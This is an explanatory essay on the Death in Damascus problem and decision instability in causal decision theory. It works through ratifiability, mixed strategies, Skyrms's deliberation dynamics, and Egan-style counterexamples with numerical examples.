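# Death in Damascus and the instability of causal decision theory

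## What is Death in Damascus, and why does each choice look wrong once made?

Death in Damascus is a problem in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to do given one's beliefs and desires. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published it in 1978 in the paper *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. A man must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death, who is good at predicting people's choices, is already waiting in the city where he expects to find him, and the man knows this. Once the man decides to flee, he has reason to think that Death is in Aleppo and that he would be safer staying. If he decides to stay instead, he has reason to think Death is in Damascus, so fleeing looks safer.

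The same paper introduced causal decision theory (CDT) in print. CDT is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, given one's beliefs about what one cannot influence. Gibbard and Harper took the idea from Robert Stalnaker, who had proposed it in a 1972 letter. They supported the theory and published it together with the best-known puzzle about it.

### The story and its older versions

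Armendt (2019) quotes the 1978 case in full in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then recovers and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. That night the terrified man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo. The next day Death knocks at the door of the room where the man is hiding. He protests that he expected Death to look for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised the day before because he knew he was to find the man in Aleppo.

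Gibbard and Harper borrowed the story. In a note on their source, reproduced on the web page *Death in Damascus*, they mention W. Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* (1933) and John O'Hara's novel *Appointment in Samarra* (1934), which prints Maugham's version on a facing page. They add that the story is surely much older. Maugham set it in Baghdad and made Death the narrator. A merchant's servant sees Death make what he takes for a threatening gesture in the market, borrows his master's horse and gallops to Samarra. When the merchant complains, Death explains that the gesture was only a start of surprise at seeing the servant in Baghdad, since they had an appointment that night in Samarra.

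Maugham's source was probably a Sufi parable by the ninth-century writer Fudail ibn Ayad, according to the website Creature and Creator. The Babylonian Talmud has an older, related tale, which Zenpundit's *The reversal of Maugham’s Samarra* presents alongside Maugham's text. In it, King Solomon learns that the Angel of Death is about to take two of his scribes, Elihoreph and Ahyah, and sends them away to save them. Rabbi Yohanan draws the moral that a man's feet lead him to the place where he is wanted. The meeting place varies between versions. Black Gate's *Edith Wharton, Jean Cocteau, and an Ancient Mesopotamian Tale* lists Samarra, the district of Luz in the Talmud, and India in an Islamic telling that also features Solomon.

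In these stories about fate, the fugitive doesn't know where his appointment is, and he keeps it by running. A decision theorist could not fault his choice, since nothing the fugitive knows counts against Aleppo.

### From a tale to a decision problem

Gibbard and Harper changed what the man knows. In their version, Death works from an appointment book that gives a time and place for each person. The entries are fixed weeks in advance, based on highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book correctly states the city where he will be at the stated time. The man knows all this, and knows that he has an appointment tomorrow, but not in which city. He would take his own presence in either Damascus or Aleppo as strong evidence that the book names that city.

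The entry is weeks old, so nothing he does tonight can change it, but the predictions are reliable enough that his choice is good evidence about it. The "if and only if" means that his death is not inevitable, since one of the two cities is safe. The man in the tale would have lived if he had stayed in Damascus, because the book listed Aleppo. But he doesn't know which city is safe when he chooses, and his main evidence about it is his own decision.

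Harper (2022) recalls in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* that a draft of his joint paper with Gibbard came out of a long evening's discussion in the spring of 1975, when Gibbard was staying at his house during a conference. Harper gives Gibbard most of the credit for the paper and calls the case "Gibbard's Death in Damascus". The case may have been added late, since the draft freely available online doesn't include it.

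To say exactly what goes wrong for the man, one needs some notation. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Let survival count 100 and death 0. The man's outcome depends on his act and on the entry in the book:

| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 100 | 0 |

CDT ranks acts by their causal expected utility. Write A for an act, K for a state of the world that the act cannot influence (here, what the book names), P for the man's present credences and u(A, K) for the value of doing A when K holds. Then:

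U(A) = sum over K of P(K) × u(A, K)

The credence in each state is the same for every act, because the act does not affect the state. Gibbard and Harper instead wrote the formula with the probabilities of conditionals, such as "if I went to Aleppo, the book would name Aleppo". The two versions agree here, because the book's contents do not depend on where the man goes and the conditional is therefore as probable as the statement that the book names Aleppo.

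The rival view is evidential decision theory (EDT), on which one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. Its formula differs in one place:

V(A) = sum over K of P(K given A) × u(A, K)

Here the credence in each state is the one the man would have if he learned that he does A. Gibbard and Harper used V for "value", how good the news of an act would be, and U for "utility", the act's power to bring about what one wants.

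*Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard 1992) supports the causal formula with an example. Gibbard has won two prizes, of $58 and $67, and can collect only if he marks the correct total, $125, on a multiple-choice test. He is slow at arithmetic but always right. Before doing the sum, he can reasonably believe that if he is going to mark $130, then $130 is the correct total. It would be foolish to conclude from this that he should mark $130, the largest figure on offer, because he has no reason to think that if he *were* to mark $130, the total *would be* $130. The man in Damascus is in a similar position. He can believe that if he is going to Aleppo, Death is probably there, and that if he is staying, Death is probably in Damascus. But he cannot believe both that he would die if he went and that he would die if he stayed, since the book names only one city.

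### How the advice reverses

Suppose now that Death predicts correctly 90% of the time, whichever city a person chooses, and that the man starts with credence 0.7 that the book names Damascus. (A man who thought himself 75% likely to stay would have this credence: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.) His causal expected utilities are:

- U(stay) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30
- U(flee) = 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

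Under CDT he should flee, so he makes up his mind to flee and goes to buy a camel. But now he is sure that he will be in Aleppo, and Death foresees such things nine times in ten. His credence that the book names Aleppo rises to 0.9, and his credence in Damascus drops to 0.1. The same formula now gives:

- U(flee) = 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10
- U(stay) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90

Fleeing was ahead by 40 points, but now staying is ahead by 80. If he gives up the camel and becomes sure that he will stay, the values swap again, even though the book never changes. His credence that Death will be in Damascus rises to 0.9, so staying is worth 10 and fleeing is worth 90.

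If q is the man's credence that he will flee, then staying is worth 10 + 80q and fleeing is worth 90 − 80q. The more he expects to flee, the better staying looks. The two acts tie, at 50 each, only when q is one half. For the symmetric case, Harper states more generally that staying has the higher causal utility whenever the probability of Aleppo is above one half, and fleeing does whenever the probability of Damascus is above one half.

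The man could act on his first calculation and ignore the rest, but he would then be acting on beliefs he no longer holds. Armendt insists that a rational choice should rest on all of one's relevant beliefs at the time one makes it, and by the time the man is saddling the camel, those include the belief that he is leaving.

This is decision instability, in which deciding on any available act gives one evidence that another would be better. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, describes Death in Damascus as the classic case. Instability can also arise without a predictor. Gibbard imagines a gene that makes smoking cause cancer in its carriers and also makes them reckless enough to smoke in exactly this situation. Someone who enjoys smoking and decides to smoke learns that he probably has the gene and ought to stop, but if he decides to abstain, he learns that he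 probably lacks it and could have smoked safely.

EDT produces no such reversal. Given that the man flees, the probability that the book names Damascus is 0.1, so V(flee) = 0.1 × 100 = 10. By the same reasoning, V(stay) = 10. These values don't change as he makes up his mind, because each already assumes that he performs the act, so a follower of EDT stays indifferent between the cities. EDT is more stable than CDT, but hardly more useful for deciding where to go. Khan (2023) reports in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that, on the received view, neither theory in its simple form picks out an act when the payoffs are symmetric.

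CDT's advice is stable in Newcomb's problem, the older puzzle on which CDT and EDT first disagreed. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would also take a transparent box holding $1,000. Whatever the agent's credence that the million is there, taking both boxes is causally better by $1,000. Learning that one is about to take both is bad news about the million, but it gives no reason to leave the $1,000. In Death in Damascus, too, an act is evidence about something it cannot affect, but there each act is also evidence that the other would be better.

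### What Gibbard and Harper concluded, and what critics object to

Khan reports that Gibbard and Harper considered indecision the correct answer here, because neither choice is ratifiable. A ratifiable act is one that still has the highest causal expected utility supposing one has decided on it, and the calculation above shows that neither city meets this condition. They therefore did not treat the case as a refutation of their theory. On this reading, CDT correctly describes a man for whom no choice will look best once he has made it. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, agrees that the case does not refute CDT but thinks it shows that the theory needs generalizing to handle unstable decisions. That seems the fairer verdict, since the man must still be in one city or the other tomorrow. Gibbard was less sure by 1992, when he wrote about his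 smoking gene example and wondered whether there might be no ideally rational thing to do in such a situation.

Critics object that CDT gives no steady advice, that it permits foreseeable regret, and that people who follow it do badly against the predictor. These three objections are easy to confuse.

Reed Richter used unstable cases against CDT in the 1980s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry records, and Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood have since held that deliberation ought to settle on an option. A man who followed the simple calculation from moment to moment would turn back every time he felt sure of his direction. Armendt defends CDT by replying that its advice is sound at each moment. The advice changes because the man's beliefs change, and a theory that kept recommending Aleppo after he had come to expect Death there would be worse. It is a separate question whether deliberating longer,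 or leaving the choice to a coin, would let him settle on a choice.

Suppose it did settle him, with his credence in each city at exactly one half. Both acts would then be worth 50, and CDT would permit either. Suppose he picks Aleppo. On the road, now certain of where he is going, he will value fleeing at 10 and staying at 90 and wish he had stayed, and he could have worked this out before he left. So the objection about regret remains even if CDT can answer the one about instability. Harper explains that, for Frank Arntzenius, a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. James Joyce accepts that the regret will occur but denies that it counts against the choice. A follower of EDT is no better off in the same two-city problem, because once he has gone anywhere, he too will come to believe that the other city was probably the safe one. If foreseeable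 regret is a mark of irrationality, a man who has only these two options, and who is bound to end up sure of one of them, cannot avoid it by adopting a different theory.

The complaint about results concerns how many people die. If Death is right 90% of the time, nine in ten of those who settle on a city die. But this is true whether they chose by CDT, by EDT or by whim, so the death rate in the original problem cannot count against CDT in particular. Ahmed's objection depends on adding another option. Schwarz's *Dicing with death* describes Ahmed's version, in which the man can pay a small fee to let a coin toss that Death cannot predict choose for him. Paying would cut his chance of dying to one half, yet CDT seems to advise against it. Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) ask which output of one's decision procedure would have the best results wherever anyone runs or models that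 procedure. They claim an advantage over CDT largely in cases where some act really would improve the odds.

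## Can a mixed strategy or longer deliberation give a stable answer?

The man in Damascus could stop changing his mind by tossing a coin to make the choice, or by deliberating until his opinion settles. In the 1980s, William Harper argued for randomizing the choice, while Brian Skyrms developed a mathematical model of deliberation. Both drew on Richard Jeffrey's idea of a decision that still looks right once one has made it.

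### A test that neither city passes

Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the standard statement of EDT. Newcomb's problem convinced him that his formula sometimes picks out the wrong act, as Skyrms recounts in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990). To repair the formula, Jeffrey proposed in the second edition (1983) that a rational choice should be ratifiable, meaning that it is still the best by the beliefs one would have after finally deciding on it.

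The test needs a way to score the acts that the agent would be turning down. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, scored them causally. Write U_A(B) for the causal expected utility of an act B on the supposition that one has chosen A:

U_A(B) = sum over K of P(K given A) × u(B, K)

An act A is ratifiable if U_A(A) is at least as great as U_A(B) for every alternative B. U_A(B) combines the credences you would have on supposing A with the payoffs of B. When B is A itself, the formula gives V(A), the evidential value of A. The test therefore compares A's value as news with the value of what each alternative would bring about if that news were true.

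If Death is right with probability r and the man supposes he has chosen one city, that city has an expected value of 100(1 − r) and the other has 100r. The earlier figures of 10 and 90 assume r = 0.9, but the other city has the higher expected value, whichever one he has chosen, whenever Death does better than chance.

### A coin against Death

Harper recast the case as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The man chooses a city, Death chooses where to look for him, and neither choice affects the other. Harper scored death at −100 and a reprieve at 0, which correspond to 0 and 100 on the scale used here.

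Suppose the man adopts a mixed strategy, fixing the probability of each act and letting chance select one. Let p be the probability that he stays in Damascus. The strategy is worth 100(1 − p) if Death waits in Damascus and 100p if Death waits in Aleppo. Harper assumes that Death can predict which mixture the man adopts but not which act chance will select, so Death waits wherever the man is more likely to be. If the man stays with probability 0.6, Death waits in Damascus and the strategy is worth 40. If p is 0.5, Death does equally well in either city, and the man's expected utility is 50 (−50 on Harper's scale) wherever Death waits.

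This half-and-half mixture is also ratifiable. If the man has decided to toss a fair coin, he has no reason to expect Death in one city rather than the other. Staying, fleeing and tossing are then all worth 50, so neither staying nor fleeing is better than tossing. An uneven mixture is not ratifiable. For example, deciding to stay with probability 0.6 is evidence that Death will be in Damascus, and if Death is there, fleeing outright would be worth 100.

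The coin can guarantee 50 without being ratifiable. If the man believed that Death always writes "Damascus" for people who toss coins, the coin would still be worth 50, but fleeing would be worth 100, so the coin would not be ratifiable. Harper gets ratifiability by assuming that the man's credences about Death, given the mixture, are the average of his credences given the choice of each city. He grants that this might not hold in every case.

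On this analysis, the instability is not peculiar to CDT. No fixed move is best in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can predict you, and few people think this refutes game theory. Harper therefore proposed that if you have any ratifiable options, you should choose the one with the highest causal expected utility, calculated with your current credences.

The restriction to ratifiable options can be expensive, as a game devised by Skyrms shows. A very good predictor has placed money under three shells according to which one she expects you to take:

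| | She predicts shell 1 | She predicts shell 2 | She predicts shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Take shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Take shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable shell, since deciding on shell 2 is evidence that one should switch to shell 3, and vice versa. Someone who follows the rule and must pick a single shell therefore has to take shell 1 and its ten cents. Harper again recommends mixing, here by choosing shell 2 two-thirds of the time and shell 3 one-third of the time. This mixture is ratifiable, and is worth about $73 if the predictor's forecasts divide in the same proportions. So the rule is sensible here, provided that one is free to randomise.

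### When Death punishes coin-tossers

Paul Weirich objected that the man may not be free to toss a coin. In a 1985 version that Armendt describes, Death knows if the man uses a coin, abandons his appointments and finds the man wherever he is. Tossing is then worth 0 and is no more ratifiable than going to either city. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, adds the less fanciful objection that there might be no true randomising in a deterministic world. Skyrms notes that randomising might also cost too much.

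Without the coin, no option in Damascus is ratifiable, so Harper's rule gives no recommendation. Harper had no qualms about this, and called cases with no ratifiable option "genuinely pathological". Weirich replied that some choice is still rational and that a complete theory should identify it. His own proposal discounts circular objections. In Damascus, the objection to staying favors fleeing and the objection to fleeing favors staying, so both cities remain eligible. The man then compares how he would fare in each city if Death had foreseen his going there. When the payoffs are symmetric, the cities tie and he may go to either.

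Weirich (1988), in *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, proves that this method yields a solution in every finite decision problem. The method goes outside pure CDT, because the comparison in its last step lets the prediction vary with the act. Armendt thinks that a problem that forbids coins limits the man artificially, but that adding a coin and solving the enlarged problem does not solve the original one. The second point seems a fair objection to Harper, since a player without a coin still has to make a move, and calling his predicament pathological does not help him much.

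### Thinking until the credences settle

Skyrms's approach, set out at length in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (Skyrms 1990), treats making up one's mind as a process in time and does not require a coin. The deliberator starts in what Skyrms calls a state of indecision, a set of credences about which act he will perform. His calculations give him evidence about his choice, and so about anything correlated with it, such as the entry in Death's book.

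Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, gives Skyrms's reason for not simply doing whatever looks best after one calculation. If a deliberator thinks that further reflection might change his decision, and reflecting has no downside for him, it would be incoherent for him to stop.

If Death is certain to match the man's choice, the man's credence that the book names Damascus always equals his credence that he will stay. If both credences start at 0.6, one round of deliberation goes as follows.

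1. He computes the causal expected utilities. Staying is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 and fleeing is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60.
2. He computes the value of the status quo, which is the average of those utilities weighted by his credences in the acts: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48.
3. He compares each act with the status quo. Skyrms calls an act's advantage over it the act's covetability, Cov(A), and sets this to zero if the act is no better. Here Cov(flee) = 60 − 48 = 12 and Cov(stay) = 0.
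4. He shifts credence towards the better act by the rule P'(A) = (kP(A) + Cov(A)) / (k + sum of Cov), where P' is his new credence and k is a positive number that measures his caution. The higher k is, the less he moves.
5. He updates his beliefs about Death to fit his new credences about himself, and starts again.

With k = 100, his new credence in staying is 60 / 112, or about 0.536. His credence that Death is in Damascus falls to the same value, so fleeing still looks better but by less, and the next shift is smaller. With k = 10, the same advantage of 12 lowers his credence in staying much further, to 6 / 22, or about 0.27. He now expects to flee, so staying looks far better, and his credence in staying then rises above where it began.

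| Round | Credence in staying, k = 100 | Credence in staying, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 0.516 | 0.831 |
| 3 | 0.508 | 0.128 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.884 |

The cautious man (k = 100) approaches one half, while the hasty man (k = 10) ends up alternating indefinitely between about 0.11 and 0.89. Close to one half, each round multiplies the distance from one half by roughly 1 − 50/k. For k = 100 that factor is 0.5, so the distance halves. For k = 10 it is −4, so he lands on the other side and four times as far out. The process settles when k is above 25, although between 25 and 50 he still overshoots by a smaller amount each time. If Death is right only 90% of the time, the man's credences about himself are weaker evidence about the book, and the process settles for any k above 20.

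The story doesn't fix k, which depends on the man's temperament and on the units. If survival counted 1,000 instead of 100, he would need ten times the caution to behave the same way. Readers can try different values of k in *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), Wolfgang Schwarz's online simulator, which includes Death in Damascus as an example and suggests raising k if no equilibrium appears.

### Is the oscillation real?

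A deliberational equilibrium is a state that another round of deliberation would leave unchanged. In the symmetric Damascus case, the man is in equilibrium when he gives each city a credence of one half. This equilibrium does not depend on the particular rule above. Pacuit describes a family of rules that "seek the good". They raise the credence of an act only if it is better than the status quo, and they raise the total credence of the better acts whenever there are any. These rules all have the same fixed points, though they can follow different paths and may not reach one.

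In an appendix to Harper's later essay, in *Meaning, Decision, and Norms*, Skyrms proves that continuous deliberation always leads the man towards a credence of one half in staying. Suppose his credences change smoothly and always towards the better act. When his credence in staying is above one half, fleeing looks better and that credence falls, and when it is below one half, it rises. He cannot get from one side to the other without passing through one half, where he has no reason to move. His credence therefore keeps getting closer to one half from any starting point short of certainty.

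So the oscillation comes from revising one's credence in jumps. The jumps are as large as possible for a man who is certain he will go to Aleppo, then certain he will stay in Damascus, and so on, because his credence in staying alternates between 0 and 1 without end. Sona Ghosh, also for Harper's essay, found a milder oscillation by computer. She applied the update rule with k = 1 to a related problem, in which being ready to shoot a tyrant is evidence of a brain lesion that spoils one's aim. The credence in shooting ended up jumping between about 0.07 and 0.86.

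Skyrms thinks it would be strange for a deliberator not to notice such a cycle, so he lets the man shorten his jumps by a fixed fraction each time he has crossed the midpoint and come back. With that change, even the man with the camel converges, and Skyrms proves the same for a large class of jumping rules. This is a believable account of someone who learns from his own dithering, but it is an extra assumption about him and not part of CDT itself. *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory* (2020) argues more generally that a decision situation can leave some qualitative features of rational deliberation undetermined.

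The update rule can also raise a credence of zero, which ordinary learning from evidence never does. A man who is certain that he will stay values fleeing at 100, and with k = 100 the rule lowers his credence that he will stay from 1 to one half in one round. According to Pacuit, Skyrms holds that someone absolutely sure of what he will do has no need to deliberate, so the model is best kept for people who are still undecided.

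Reaching equilibrium can also be a bad idea. Schwarz imagines a Death who is right only 60% of the time and whose sister watches the man, killing him at once if he ends up unsure what to do. He does better to pick a city, although neither city is ratifiable. The sister punishes indecision, much as Weirich's vengeful Death punishes tossing a coin.

### A tie between the cities

If deliberation brings the man to a probability of one half for each city, the cities tie. His preferences stop reversing, but only because he no longer prefers either city. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce nevertheless hold that a rational choice should be made from this equilibrium. Armendt doesn't require the man to reach it, and concludes that anyone who can see where the deliberation is heading should skip the rest and just pick a city.

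Skyrms reaches the same tie by a different argument. Suppose the man knows he will do whatever has the highest causal expected utility, and expects no further information. If he thought Death more likely to be in Damascus, he would know he was going to flee to Aleppo, and so would expect Death there instead. If he thought Death more likely to be in Aleppo, the same reasoning would lead him to expect Death in Damascus. Only equal credences are consistent with what he knows about himself, and then only if he does not know how he will break the tie.

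Tossing a coin does not break the tie either. Gibbard pointed out that the half-and-half mixture is only weakly self-ratifying. Once the man has decided to toss the coin, he thinks tossing, staying and fleeing are equally good, so expected utility gives him no reason to prefer the toss. The toss is the only option he would still find as good as any other after deciding on it, but Gibbard doubted whether that should count in its favour. By 2022 Harper, who had defended ratifiability as a requirement for decades, was considering giving it up, though he wrote in his essay that he still had reservations.

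In 1986 Harper connected the coin and the deliberation more closely. On his view, if the man's reasoning shapes his intentions, the man has "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device" once he arrives at a probability of one half for each city. If he is then forced to choose, or acts on a whim, he will carry out the half-and-half mixture without a coin. Khan explains that in Skyrms's model, by contrast, the man has only the two cities to choose from, and a credence of one half is a state of indecision, not a mixture he has chosen.

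Harper's remark holds only if the man's credence about where he will go matches the real chance, and it may not. He can be unsure where he will go and still habitually stay at home whenever he cannot decide. If Death knows about this habit, the appointment book will list Damascus.

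## What should one do when the options are unequal?

A tie between the cities is easy to accept when they are equally good. Suppose instead that the man's mother lives in Damascus, so that staying lets him visit her whether or not Death comes. Harper adds 5 to both outcomes of staying to represent the visit:

| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 5 | 105 |
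| Flee to Aleppo | 100 | 0 |

Under EDT, the man should now stay. If Death is right 90% of the time, the expected value is 15 given that he stays and 10 given that he flees. But staying is still not ratifiable, because once he had decided to stay, fleeing would have an expected value of 90, compared with 15 for staying. The visit would have to be worth at least 80 for staying to be ratifiable.

### Two probabilities that come apart

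Write d for the man's credence that the book names Damascus. His causal expected utilities are:

- U(stay) = 5d + 105(1 − d) = 105 − 100d
- U(flee) = 100d

Both cities are worth 52.5 when d = 0.525. If Death never errs, the man's credence that the book names a city equals his credence that he will be there, so deliberation settles when he is 52.5% confident that he will stay.

A man who wants the highest guaranteed expected payoff against Death must solve a different equation. If he stays in Damascus with probability p, his expected payoff is 100 − 95p when Death waits in Damascus and 105p when Death waits in Aleppo. The smaller of these is largest at p = 0.5, where both equal 52.5.

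Harper's paper gives one half as the answer to both problems. This is correct for the guarantee (−47.5 on his scale) but not for the fixed point of deliberation. At a credence of one half, staying is worth 55 and fleeing only 50, so the man would still lean towards Damascus. For the same reason, the half-and-half mixture is no longer ratifiable on Harper's own assumption about how mixing affects credences. The mixture with p = 0.525 is ratifiable, but it guarantees only about 50.1. In the symmetric problem, a fair coin gives both the best guarantee and the fixed point, but with even a small bonus they require different mixtures. A similar correction applies to Khan, who sets the penalty for fleeing at a tenth of the value of survival. With her payoffs, the equilibrium probability of fleeing is about 0.45, not the 0.474 she prints.

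In papers from the mid-1980s, including *Rationality Revisited* (1984), Reed Richter argued that such cases favour EDT, which can recommend the better city. He also devised a more forceful example, a game that Schwarz retells in *Ah, sh, push it!* (2008). You and another person sit in separate rooms, each with a button. If both of you push, you each get €10. If only one pushes, you each get €100, and if neither does, you each lose €1,000. You expect the other person to do whatever you do.

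Under EDT you should push, since gaining €10 is better than losing €1,000. Under CDT pushing is unstable, because once you are sure that the other person will push, you would get €100 by not pushing. Harper replies that you should push with probability 0.9244. If your partner independently uses the same mixture, you can each expect about €16.80, compared with €10 if you both push for certain. This is a good answer if your partner matches your mixture, but a much worse one if your partner somehow matches what you end up doing.

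### Egan's cases and the demand for no regrets

Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) presents the best-known challenge of this kind. In Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is fairly confident that only a psychopath would press the button. In Murder Lesion, Mary is thinking of shooting her rival and knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim.

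At first Paul thinks he is probably not a psychopath, and Mary thinks she would probably hit her target, so CDT favours pressing and shooting. Egan and most of the people he asked found these acts irrational, since anyone about to perform one should expect it to turn out badly. Unlike the man in Damascus, Paul and Mary also have a safe alternative, since doing nothing leaves things as they are.

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, agreed that such cases reveal a fault in CDT, although he had no strong intuition against pushing the button. He was troubled by the foreseeable regret. In his version, Psycho Johnny gets −100 if he pushes the button and is a psychopath, 10 if he pushes it and is not, and 0 if he does not push it. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but it would be 0.9 if he learned he was going to push and 0 if he learned he was not.

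Pushing is initially worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. Once Johnny is sure he will push, pushing is worth −89 (Arntzenius prints −80), and he regrets his decision. If he becomes sure that he will not push, pushing is worth 10, and he regrets that decision too.

Arntzenius's remedy, deliberational decision theory, requires a rational person's credences about his own acts to be in equilibrium when he finishes deliberating. If s is Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath, the two acts tie when −100s + 10(1 − s) = 0, which gives s = 1/11. Since only pushing would be evidence that he is a psychopath, s is 0.9 times his credence that he will push, so that credence must be 10/99, or about 10%. Arntzenius gives 9/110 for s and 10/110 for the credence that Johnny will push. With those figures, pushing would have an expected utility of 1, so Johnny would have reason to go on deliberating.

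This theory assesses Johnny's credences, not his actions, which Arntzenius admits is odd. He prefers it to supposing that Johnny has a chance device in his head, because few people have one. He also does not think that Johnny should switch to EDT, because its followers can foresee regret in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a follower of EDT registers her choice of one box and then sees inside both before collecting anything. Whatever she sees, she will think that taking both would be better, and she knew this when she chose.

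### Joyce's unexamined card

Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, thinks that Egan misapplied CDT and that CDT needs no repair. In Joyce's version of Murder Lesion, killing a despot called Alfred is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30, and refraining is worth 0. One person in five has the lesion. 80% of people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, while 10% of people without it shoot, and they always hit.

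If this is all you know, your credence should be 0.2 that you have the lesion and 0.24 that you will shoot. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, which is more than refraining is worth. Joyce accepts the calculation but denies that you may act on it yet. Under a principle he calls Full Information, you should act on your estimates only if they take account of all the freely available evidence about what your acts would cause.

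He compares this with a Blackjack player who has seen one of her cards, a seven, but has not looked at the other. She should take another card if her total is 16 or less. Without looking, she puts her chance of having at least 17 at 0.4, so asking for another card has the higher expected payoff. Her calculation may be right, but she would be foolish to act on it when she could look at her other card for free.

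In Murder Lesion, your own inclination is evidence you have not yet considered. If you think you are free to do as you judge best, noticing that shooting seems better makes you more confident that you will shoot. Two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so you also become more confident that you have it, and shooting looks less attractive. Your confidence stops changing when your credence in the lesion is 0.25, because the expected utility of shooting is then 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as that of not shooting, and CDT permits either act. If your credences about the lesion given each act have not changed, you are by then about 32% confident that you will shoot.

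CDT's recommendation depends on whether your inclination is evidence about the lesion. If a chance process in your brain produced the lesion one time in five at the moment you chose, your inclination would not be evidence about it, and CDT would recommend shooting. Joyce thinks this is correct, because you would be accepting a bet with a four-in-five chance of winning 10 and a one-in-five chance of losing 30.

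You will regret whichever act you choose in the original case, and Joyce disagrees with Arntzenius about how this matters. Joyce thinks foreseen regret matters only if it gives you a reason to change your present estimates. If an expert tells you that you will regret eating a certain hot pepper, you have learned something about the pepper and should probably not eat it. In the equilibrium of Murder Lesion, you have already taken the corresponding evidence into account. You know that you will regret shooting if you shoot, but you think there is only a 25% chance that you have the lesion and the regret would be warranted. The chance that regret after refraining would be warranted is 75%. Shooting is 30 units worse than refraining if you have the lesion, and refraining is 10 units worse than shooting if you don't, so the expected loss from choosing wrongly is 7.5 either way.

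Joyce's account explains more than Arntzenius's. On both accounts, deliberation ends where the acts have equal expected utility, but Joyce derives this from the ordinary requirement that one use the available evidence, and he does not have to promise a choice free of regret.

### Is the equilibrium necessary, and can one act on it?

Armendt argues that CDT doesn't need even Joyce's Full Information requirement. That requirement applies when evidence is freely available, but deliberation takes time. If Alfred is about to leave the room and you have no time to reflect, your credence in the lesion is still 0.2, and shooting is the better act by your present beliefs. Armendt thinks CDT is right to recommend shooting in that case.

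Armendt also has an explanation of Egan's intuition. Readers imagine Mary inclined to shoot, notice that she therefore probably has the lesion, and conclude that she should refrain. They stop after one step of deliberation. If they then imagined her inclined to refrain, they would notice that she probably lacks the lesion and could shoot safely.

Armendt seems right that CDT can guide people who never reach equilibrium. The equilibrium can be hard to find when the payoffs are unequal, as the slips in Harper's, Arntzenius's and Khan's figures show. The drawback of Armendt's view is that whether Mary ought to shoot can depend on how long she has had to think.

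*A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) raises a different problem with using a mixture to carry out the equilibrium. In its example, Tom and Tim are brothers, and you think they are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. A bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But suppose you must bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. You are now certain to lose, because the brothers' species determines both which bet you make and which bet wins.

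The same thing happens if Death foresees where the man will actually be, not just which mixture he adopts. With the 5-point bonus and a Death who never errs, staying with probability 0.525 is worth only about 2.6, not the 52.5 it seems to be worth when we average the two cities, because the man never escapes and has only a 52.5% chance of seeing his mother. Once he settles on the mixture, he would rather go to either city outright. Plommer proves that no act, mixed or pure, is ratifiable in any two-act, two-state problem of this kind, provided the agent's credences about the state depend only on the act he ends up performing. Similarly, if your partner in Richter's game always ends up doing what you do, Harper's mixture brings an expected loss of about €66 instead of a gain of €16.80.

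This removes the main attraction of Arntzenius's theory, since no decision is then free from regret. It damages Joyce's view less. Plommer tentatively accepts Joyce's reasons for ending deliberation with the equilibrium credences, and rejects only his further claim that any random mixture of the acts is as good as choosing one of them. Plommer also concludes that if no available choice is ratifiable, rationality cannot require one to make a ratifiable choice.

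### The pull of the safer act

Many people will still think it foolish to shoot. On Joyce's own figures, two-thirds of shooters miss, so shooters average about −16.7, while everyone who refrains gets 0. A theory that treats the acts as tied seems to leave out this difference.

Joyce replies that intuitions about risk are often mistaken. People favor the status quo and take fewer risks for a gain than they would to avoid a loss. He therefore redescribes the problem so that Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people. Letting him go is now worth −10, killing him is worth 0, and shooting and missing is worth −40. Each value is 10 lower than before, which should make no difference to the choice, yet some people become much less comfortable with not shooting.

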